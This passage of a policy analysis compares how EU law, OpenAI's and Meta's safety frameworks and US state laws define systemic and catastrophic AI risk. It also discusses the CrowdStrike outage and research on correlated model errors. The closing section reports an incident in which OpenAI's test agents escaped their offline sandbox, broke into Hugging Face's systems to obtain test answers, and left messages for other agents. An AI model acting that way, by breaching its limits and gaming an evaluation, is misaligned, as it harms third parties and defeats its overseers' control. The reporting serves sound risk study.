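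The Institute particularly criticized measures that nobody had shown to work. TikTok's report described a tool that limits daily screen time, but neither the report nor the independent audit addressed whether the tool was effective. Documents from American lawsuits show that TikTok's own staff expected such tools to make little difference.

Few platforms define systemic risk at all. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, notes that those that do stay close to the Act's wording, and criticises X for shifting responsibility to "bad actors" who misuse its service. Watolla also compares how social media companies rate severity in their 2024 reports:

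| Company | What it considers for severity | Levels of severity |
|---|---|---|
| X | scope, scale, remediability | 5 |
| Google | scope, remediability | no scale |
| Meta | scope, nature of the impact, affected group | 5 |
| TikTok | scope, scale, nature of the impact, affected group | 5 |

Scope is roughly the number of people affected. Remediability, a term from human-rights practice, is how far someone can repair the harm, and is close to the reversibility in recital 79. X and Google include remediability in their ratings. Meta and TikTok do not list it, and the table does not show whether they consider it under the nature of the impact.

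Even when a platform scores remediability, combining it with other factors into a single score can hide it. Suppose a platform rates each factor from 1 to 5 and averages the ratings. A fake nude of one teenager might get 1 for scope, 4 for scale and 5 for remediability (where 5 means beyond repair). A wave of fraudulent advertisements might get 5, 3 and 2. Both average 3.3, although the platform could refund the fraud victims but could not restore the teenager's privacy. The companies do not necessarily calculate severity this way, but any single score hides this difference unless they also publish the rating for each factor.

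Platforms rate each risk twice, before and after their safeguards. Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5 before safeguards and tier 2 after them. X rated the risk as low even after considering whether the harm could be remedied. Good safeguards make such a harm less likely and may limit its spread, but they hardly make it easier to repair the harm to a victim whose image has already circulated. A low final rating for an irreversible harm therefore depends mostly on the platform's belief that the harm will rarely happen, and the published reports give little evidence for that belief.

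The European Board for Digital Services could have compared these methods in its first annual report on systemic risks, but in Watolla's view it mostly summarised what platforms and civil society groups had told it. The report does not show which risks are most common on which services, and it lists safeguards without judging whether they work, although Article 35 asks for best practices. Watolla also objects that the Board considered only harms that had already happened. That criticism is doubtful because the sentence it relies on, which says that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", could just as well mean that the listed risks have not necessarily led to harm.

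The Commission has begun to test the ratings itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess how severe and probable the risk was, and that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. The investigation had begun in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier, so the Grok case isn't late by comparison.

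### Spread among users and spread through products

The two laws use the same term for different kinds of spread:

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | providers of the most capable general-purpose models | platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| How the law describes systemic risk | a definition with three conditions | four listed categories and no definition |
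| How harm spreads | from a model into the products built on it | among the users of one service |
| What the public sees | a summary, if necessary | the risk assessment and audit reports |
| Maximum fine for breach of these duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of turnover |

Grok's images of undressed people fit easily under the DSA's categories of illegal content, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. They are a poor fit for the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker models can also undress people in photographs. The new element was Grok's place inside a large social network, which the AI Act's definition largely leaves out.

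*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh call Grok on X a nearly perfect example of a risk that comes from combining a model with a platform. They object that the AI Act looks for the source of risk in the capabilities of a single model, whereas research on finance looks at how the parts of a system interact. From definitions in several fields, they derive four criteria for systemic risk: the scale of the harm, collective harm beyond the sum of individual cases, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets harm spread unpredictably. The DSA's categories leave room for all four, whether the technology is old or new. One weakness of the list is that speed is not a separate criterion. If the surge had been slower, X would have had time to delete many pictures before anyone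 copied them.

They consider the DSA incomplete too. They think both laws overlook some risks, such as harm from many AI agents interacting and chatbots spreading false information on a large scale.

The main objection to an open list is that someone still has to decide what belongs on it. Hacker and colleagues summarise several critics who make this point. Griffin expects platforms, regulators and civil society to struggle over value judgements the law leaves open. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario argue that lawyers, engineers and social scientists can legitimately describe the same risk in incompatible ways, and that nobody has a principled method for choosing between them. Palumbo's constitutional objection is similar. X's reports provide a practical example, since for three years the company in effect decided that Grok was not a risk worth assessing.

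The AI Act's closed definition still leaves providers discretion, because they have to interpret "specific to" and "significant impact". They make most of those choices in documents that the public never sees, whereas under the DSA, Vergnolle could read X's reports and point out what was missing. The better argument for the narrower law is that it requires less work and is more focused. A duty to consider every negative effect on every fundamental right can produce long reports in which the few catastrophic risks get no more attention than the many minor ones.

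A company may now be subject to both the DSA and the AI Act. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a designated platform or search engine contains a general-purpose model, its risk management is presumed to satisfy the relevant AI Act duties as well, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Help with building a biological weapon might be such a risk, although it could also count as a threat to public security under Article 34 of the DSA. ChatGPT will be an early test of this overlap. OpenAI's first DSA assessment is due in December 2026, because the duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation.

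## Company frameworks and US state laws

Under the Code, speed and irreversibility are reasons to treat a risk as systemic, but a risk can lack both and still qualify. OpenAI and Meta are stricter in their own safety policies. They reserve their heaviest safeguards for risks that meet every criterion on a short list, including that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". California and New York also set required conditions, but different ones.

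### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company chooses which dangerous capabilities to measure whenever it releases a major model. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

| Criterion | OpenAI's wording | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | it must be "possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" | harms that nobody can trace to a capability |
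| Measurable | tests exist that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | capabilities that nobody can test |
| Severe | the risk "would create severe harm" | smaller harms |
| Net new | the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" without frontier AI | harms that people could already cause as easily |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | people feel the harms at once, or can't avoid them because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate" | harms that are both slow and repairable |

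Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The last criterion uses "or", so a harm can meet it by being either fast or impossible to repair. OpenAI measures speed by how soon people feel the harm once the outcome has occurred, whereas the Code's measure is how quickly a risk can materialise compared with the response. If a group spent a year making a biological weapon, the risk would still meet OpenAI's criterion, because the deaths would begin soon after the release.

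OpenAI's "net new" test has an advantage over the AI Act's definition because it compares the risk with the tools available in about 2021. Help with a biological weapon may stop being "specific to" the most advanced models under the Act once older models can also provide it, but it would remain net new under OpenAI's test.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each capability it tracks, and none for other capabilities. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

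### What OpenAI tracked and what it removed

Three capabilities met the criteria: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI had previously assessed self-improvement as part of a wider category, model autonomy. It made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI research could be impossible to remedy.

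OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list, even though it is hard to think of a more severe or less reversible harm than a nuclear explosion. It said that outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, so the risk did poorly on the measurability criterion. OpenAI moved them to a second list, the "Research Categories", for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all the criteria. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

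Persuasion disappeared from both lists. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI wrote that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but it did not say which criterion persuasion failed. The company continued to ban the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence campaigns.

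One likely reason for excluding persuasion is severity, since a manipulated election need not kill anyone or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The other is the last criterion, since false beliefs usually spread over time and people can in principle correct them. But persuasion can also leave people with no wish to correct a false belief, because they think it is true. Reversibility is therefore a doubtful reason to exclude it.

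### Meta's four criteria

OpenAI credits Meta with part of the idea. Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework in February, two months before OpenAI's revision. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the "instantaneous or irremediable" test. To meet Meta's criteria, a risk must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta does not list measurability as a separate criterion, but a plausible risk must have at least one scenario that Meta can simulate.

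Meta acknowledges that a harm can be catastrophic and still fall outside its framework for catastrophic risk. It writes that some "catastrophic harms may not satisfy all four criteria", for instance because they may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and that it handles these through other safety processes.

Meta's new version adds loss of control, which meets the last test almost by definition, because Meta uses the term for a situation in which people lose control of an AI system and cannot feasibly regain it. The company assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, without trying to predict what would happen next or when. Even a slow catastrophe therefore qualifies if people lose the means to stop it at an early stage.

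Large-scale fraud, another risk on Meta's list, fits less well. It includes "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends victims before taking their savings. The total loss grows one victim at a time, over months or years, but each victim loses the money at once and may never recover it. Meta doesn't explain how this risk meets the last criterion, though it presumably considers each victim separately. Someone who looked at biased hiring in the same way could argue that each applicant feels the rejection immediately. The test therefore depends on what an assessor counts as one outcome, just as the Code's "asymmetric impact" depends on what counts as one event.

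Before Meta releases a model that could substantially help with a biological weapon, it needs evidence that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests. For example, Meta requires the model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions on one test, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the safeguards. Those figures are not especially demanding, but Meta's framework gives no equivalent figures for gradual harms.

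### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's criteria from April 2025 still appear to be in force. In August 2026, after one of its own models caused a security breach, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the old thresholds and rated the new Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. At the end of the month, the company was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

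OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet its legal duties. The document serves as both the company's framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the new document applies that framework to the law.

The legal document covers the Code's four specified risks, so it again includes manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI has set three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts and a real audience, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.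 But the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for more, unless OpenAI has sent it a fuller version.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

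The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. All of the harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
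- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's own. An attack that killed 400 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would not reach the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. (In its legal document, OpenAI mentions risks of more than 50 "fatalities", although the law also counts serious injuries.)

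SB 53 doesn't require the harm to be fast or permanent. A billion dollars of damage counts even if the owners rebuild everything within a year. The single-incident rule is closer to the Code's asymmetric impact, because one event has to harm many people. The rule can also exclude very large casualty totals. If criminals use a model to make chemical weapons for 30 separate attacks, and each attack kills or seriously injures 40 people, the model has contributed to 1,200 casualties, but no single incident passes the threshold of 50. A prosecutor might argue that 30 coordinated attacks are one incident, but attacks by 30 unconnected groups clearly aren't.

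The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons or through certain crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so an authority could have tried to add the 30 attacks together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments, which largely replaced its text with California's wording, including the threshold of more than 50 people and the single-incident requirement. The law takes effect in January 2027.

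The two states still differ on how quickly developers must report serious safety incidents. New York gives them 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In May 2026 OpenAI still listed California's law among the requirements it had to meet. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still called for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency, which suggests that no federal law had replaced the state rules by then.

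### Three harms compared

Three invented cases show how much the choice of conditions matters.

In the first, someone gives an AI agent a general goal, and it shuts down a power grid within an hour. Engineers need ten days to restore the supply, and 3,000 people die. In the second, recruitment products built on one model wrongly reject 200,000 older applicants a year for five years. If each of them loses €5,000, the total is

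200,000 × 5 × €5,000 = €5 billion.

In the third, AI-run accounts talk to voters for eight months before a close election and change the result.

| | Attack on the grid | Discriminatory decisions | Election manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | included | excluded, since the harm is too small, slow and partly repairable | excluded, since OpenAI removed persuasion |
| Meta's current framework | included | excluded, since it builds up gradually and is partly repairable | probably excluded, since it is not among the listed outcomes |
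| SB 53 | included if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | excluded, since there is no single incident and no listed conduct | excluded, since there is no listed conduct |
| The Code | included, as a specified risk | possible, if the risk meets the three legal conditions | included, as a specified risk |

The attack on the grid meets nearly every definition, but SB 53's has a gap. If a criminal directed every step and used the model only as an assistant, the model would not be acting without human oversight, so the attack might fall outside the definition even if it killed just as many people.

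If the losses from the discriminatory decisions were a hundred times larger, they would total €500 billion and meet OpenAI's standard for severe harm. The risk would still fail the last criterion, because the decisions accumulate slowly and courts can award compensation. Under the Code, a provider could keep the risk on its list at either size, or drop it by arguing that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

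The Code requires providers to include manipulation that unfolds over eight months in their list of risks because the drafters named manipulation, not because it fits the six characteristics well. A rule with strict conditions could also cover such a risk by naming it as an exception. The companies have no similar exception for manipulation, though OpenAI had one until April 2025.

### Whether to use conditions or considerations

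The industry argues for setting conditions on which risks get special measures because these measures are too costly and intrusive to apply to every risk. Frontier Model Forum (2025), published by an industry body for AI developers, justifies the special rules by citing extreme harms that could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered". Uplift studies, outside testers and restrictions on legitimate users make sense for a few such risks. If a company had to treat fifty risks this way, it would probably treat most of them superficially, as many platforms do in their reports under the Digital Services Act. Clear conditions also let outsiders check whether a company has left out a risk.

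There is a good economic reason to focus on speed. Suppose two harms would each cost €1 billion if nobody intervened, one within an hour and the other evenly over five years. A provider that needs six months to notice and fix a problem can prevent 90% of the slow harm but none of the fast one. Compared with a later fix, perfect safeguards before release would therefore save €1 billion for the fast harm and only €100 million for the slow one. This assumes that someone notices the slow harm and that the provider is willing to fix it, and neither is certain.

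The main weakness is that conditions do not trade off against one another. A risk that is ten times as severe gets no credit for it if it narrowly fails another test. Mistakes also add up. If an assessor has a 90% chance of judging each of five criteria correctly for a risk that really meets them all, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the risk gets onto the list is

0.9^5 ≈ 59%.

An assessor who weighs considerations can recover from one such mistake, because strong evidence on the other points may outweigh it. But an assessor who wants to drop a risk can also find some consideration to justify dropping it, and nobody can prove the decision wrong.

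Measurability is the least convincing of OpenAI's conditions, because a company can justify not tracking a harm by never developing a test for it. The Code's drafters eventually dropped a similar consideration. OpenAI's Research Categories reduce this problem by committing the company to develop tests for capabilities such as long-range autonomy. Persuasion would have fit naturally among these categories.

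Conditions are better suited to deciding which risks can stop a release, where a company needs a rule it can't easily argue its way around. They are a poor way to decide which risks to investigate, because an assessor often has to investigate a harm to learn whether it is fast or repairable. The companies' lists serve both purposes to some extent. Meta's "other processes" may deal well with gradual harms, but its scaling framework doesn't commit the company to withholding a model because of them.

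### A wait before the next model

Another way to deal with speed is to slow AI development. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. His plan for legislation also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training.

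The proposal addresses a danger that both OpenAI and Meta list. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that cuts the time for a major advance to a fifth of its 2024 length, for example to four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. In one of Meta's loss-of-control scenarios, new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. In either case, there would be too little time for any safeguard that relies on testing a model before the next one arrives.

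A fixed wait has the most effect when development is fastest. At four weeks per advance, the 2024 pace would have been about 20 weeks. If no work on the next model takes place during the wait, the number of advances per year changes as follows:

| | 20 weeks of work per advance | 4 weeks of work per advance |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 2.6 | 13 |
| 60-day wait | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 90-day wait | 1.6 | 3.1 |

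A 90-day wait reduces the number of advances by about 40% at the slower pace and by about three-quarters at the faster pace. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working on the next system during the wait.

The wait would give evaluators time to find out what a model can do, and other companies time to repair their software, before a stronger model existed. It would not slow a cyberattack that had already begun, which requires a much faster response from the company. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects suspicious activity by a model in training. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

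Much would depend on how the law defined "much stronger". If it required a wait only after a large jump in capability, a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly better models. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait, but they would still need a reliable measure of capability. A company that waited would also lose ground to any competitor that didn't, so the rule would have to bind all the leading developers. OpenAI supports the general idea. In October it called for pacing through joint action by the companies and government measures, and promised concrete proposals soon.

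## The CrowdStrike outage and shared AI models

Most of the disasters described in these frameworks and laws have not happened yet, but a single mistake in ordinary security software has already caused a fast, widespread failure without any attack. On 19 July 2024, an update from the American company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### A missing value

CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early as the computer starts. A fault in that part can crash the whole computer.

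The company regularly sends the sensor small files with new patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to check against them. This did no harm for months because the last field of every pattern held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The file sent on 19 July had a specific condition in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.

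The tests missed the fault because they also used wildcards in the last field, and the program that checks new files was based on the same wrong count of 21. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) also gives the success of four earlier files as a reason the company trusted this one, but none of those files had used the last field.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. On average, about 109,000 computers crashed per minute. The withdrawal protected computers that came online afterwards, but many that had already crashed did so again each time they started, before they could download a correction. A technician often had to go to each machine and delete the file by hand.

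CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not apply these precautions to the pattern files because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. Customers with an older sensor therefore still received the faulty file, and their computers crashed if the sensor was version 7.11 or later.

### Losses and recovery

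Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update hit less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were much larger than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. CrowdStrike's market share was also a poor guide to the effects. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts that share at 15% in 2023, but Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) reports that more than half of the 500 largest American companies used CrowdStrike. The outage disrupted about a quarter of those 500 companies, including all the airlines among them.

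Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, estimated the direct losses of these companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Healthcare lost the most, about $1.9 billion, followed by banking at $1.1 billion and airlines at $0.9 billion. The estimate came out five days after the outage and does not include smaller companies or knock-on losses at other businesses, so the true total was probably higher.

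Delta Air Lines fared much worse than its competitors. Fortune (2024) reported that it cancelled about 7,000 flights and expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million on passengers and crews. These losses total nearly two-thirds of what Parametrix had estimated for all the airlines. According to Flying's *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million*, Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and its crew-tracking system did not work properly for nearly a week. Webster (2024) found that Delta returned to normal on 25 July, four days after most other major carriers had nearly recovered.

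Healthcare Brew reports that 45,000 computers crashed at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, and staff switched to paper. They later had to update the electronic records. By 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online, which is within the normal weekly variation.

Rated on the Code's six characteristics, the outage looks like this:

| Characteristic | The CrowdStrike outage |
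|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | no, since the cause was an ordinary programming error |
| Reach-dependent | yes, since the same error in a little-used product would have done little harm |
| High velocity | yes, since millions of computers received the file within 78 minutes |
| Compounding or cascading | partly, since the crashes did not cause one another but did lead to cancelled flights and paper records |
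| Difficult or impossible to reverse | mostly no, though many repairs had to be done by hand |
| Asymmetric impact | yes, since one file caused billions of dollars in losses |

The outage would still not be a systemic risk under the AI Act, because no general-purpose model was involved.

Reversibility is the hardest to rate. The Code's "extraordinary" effort could mean the trivial effort per machine or the enormous total. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work for one person. Some of the harm was also permanent, such as a missed funeral or a cancelled appointment that was rescheduled too late.

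### A shared fault and a chain need different remedies

The CrowdStrike outage combined two mechanisms that are both called "cascading". One is a shared fault, as when a faulty component disables a million devices at once. The other is a chain, as when each bank's default ruins the next creditor. The test is whether the second thing would still have failed if the first had kept working. Two airlines with CrowdStrike's sensor would both have lost computers even if they had no dealings with each other, so that was a shared fault. Delta's crew-tracking problems led to cancellations long after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file, so that was a chain.

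Staged release is the most direct remedy for a shared fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of the computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced such stages for its pattern files and given customers more control over when they receive them. With staged release, the last customers wait longer for protection against a new attack. Each stage also has to last longer than it takes to notice a problem, or a faulty file will still reach everyone.

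The other remedy is to use more than one supplier, but this helps only if the business can run on either one alone. Suppose two products each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the business can run on either product, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If it needs both, the chance that at least one fails is about 2%, twice as high as with a single supplier.

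Neither remedy does much about a chain once it has begun. What helps there is a barrier between systems, such as paper forms, spare crews, or a booking system that keeps working when the one next to it is down. Suppose each failure causes 0.8 further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to a total of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 failures.

If each failure causes an average of 0.8 further failures, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 5, including the first. Barriers that reduce the 0.8 to 0.5 lower that total to 2. But barriers between two hospitals do not help if both receive the same faulty file from the same supplier. An assessor who only describes a risk as "cascading" has therefore not identified which remedy it needs.

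### When an AI provider goes down

AI models can create the same kind of dependence. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* distinguishes the failure of one very widely used model from the correlated failure of several models with similar training data or designs.

The simplest failure is an outage. On 10 June 2025, many requests to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's service for software developers failed for much of the day because a routine operating system update had cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. Some AI providers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, but this does not protect them when the servers fail, just as running an older version of the sensor software did not protect CrowdStrike's customers.

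A second provider would have helped that day, but having one does not always help. In November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unreachable for many users for several hours. The two models come from competing companies, but their websites both depended on Cloudflare.

An AI outage is usually easier to repair than the CrowdStrike crash, because the model runs on the provider's servers and nobody has to visit customers' machines. The harm it does in the meantime depends on who relies on the model, which assessors mostly don't know. People use far fewer models than are available. One public leaderboard listed more than 2,000 in 2025, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the number of major models that people consult in practice at three to five.

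### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A model can also fail by giving wrong answers while it is running normally. If competing models give the same wrong answers, a second supplier offers much less protection than one would expect from the 1 in 10,000 figure above.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

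Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs and used the ratings to simulate hiring. If 20 employers each interview a quarter of applicants, about 0.3% of applicants get no interview when the employers choose at random, and 75% get none when they all use one model, the same effect as in the earlier hiring example. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore excluded far fewer people than sharing one model, but far more than independent choices would. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job. Kim and colleagues also found that applicants who got a job liked it better on average when all employers used the same model, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

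In a test by Spiro, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Averaging three equally good forecasts with that correlation removes only about 15% of the variance of the error, compared with 67% for three independent ones. The correlation is weak evidence of a common flaw, because Spiro calculates the error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. The study found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, though it was too small to detect a modest effect.

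Question difficulty causes a similar problem in other studies. Two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam have not necessarily copied from each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues used, allowing for some questions being harder than others and some wrong answers being harder to rule out. Most of the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

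However, that does not show that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues could identify hard questions only by seeing which ones the models got wrong. When they looked at OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation appeared once other companies' models were added. If nearly all models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will be counted as hard under this method.

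When a hospital relies on two models and both are wrong, the remedy depends on why, even though the reason makes no difference at the moment of failure. If the models share a flaw, a sufficiently different model may help, but if the question is just hard, the hospital needs a person to check the answer.

### Programs that fail together

Computer programs are a better test in one respect, because researchers can trace a failure to its cause. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Those programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, so the problem predates AI coding agents. In the new experiment, AI agents wrote the programs in three programming languages, using models from several companies. The 48 programs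 that passed a first test then ran on a million inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometry mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

Ron and colleagues also grouped the programs in threes and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the remaining groups failed on an average of about 416 inputs, and the worst failed on 419. Voting removed most of the individual mistakes but had almost no effect on the shared one.

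### Different prompts and safeguards

One objection is that AI deployments are less uniform than copies of CrowdStrike's sensor. A bank and a school may use the same model with different instructions and safeguards, so their systems may not fail on the same day or in the same way.

For instructions, the evidence so far is against this. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems with three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They then let groups of five programs vote and measured how much of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed was actually achieved:

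| How the five programs were chosen | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| all from the same model | 24% |
| from different models | 44% |
| all with the same prompt | 42% |
| with different prompts | 44% |

How often the programs failed together depended on the model and hardly at all on the prompt. They failed together even more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. But the test used only three general prompts for programming exercises, and a company that gives a model its own documents and a narrow task changes much more than these prompts did.

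Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. Both findings can be true because the first study measured whether programs fail the same tests, and the second measured whether two wrong models choose the same wrong answer. A buyer therefore can't assume that better models are more alike or less alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls a difference in company or architecture a weak sign of independence and recommends comparing how the models behave.

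The objection is stronger for safeguards, which none of these studies tested. A help desk that can only discuss orders will not give dangerous medical advice, even if the model inside it would. A safeguard that is itself an AI model is less reassuring. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, and so overrated the weaker models.

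### Updating a model in stages

A provider can release a new model to a small share of its users first, as CrowdStrike now does with its files. This works well for crashes, which are obvious within minutes, but a bias is much harder to detect. Suppose the old model wrongly rejects 20% of suitable job applicants and the new one 23%. By a common rule of thumb, a provider would need to check about 3,000 suitable applicants for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need to know which rejected applicants were suitable, and employers rarely learn that about people they didn't hire.

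## AI in cyberattacks

CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file after 78 minutes because it had sent the file itself. In a cyberattack, the defenders first have to notice the attack, which the attacker usually tries to hide. Two cases from 2026 bear on how fast such harms develop and how few people it takes to start them. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. In October, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, rushed out fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had learned to exploit with the help of AI.

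### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents (programs in which a model carries out many steps by itself) had broken into part of the company's internal systems. Hugging Face did not know at the time whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they were its own.

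OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off safeguards that normally block such work and had given the models no direct access to the internet. The models found a way online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them without being told to. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models didn't improve their scores.

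| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident, closes some gaps and later lets the tests resume |
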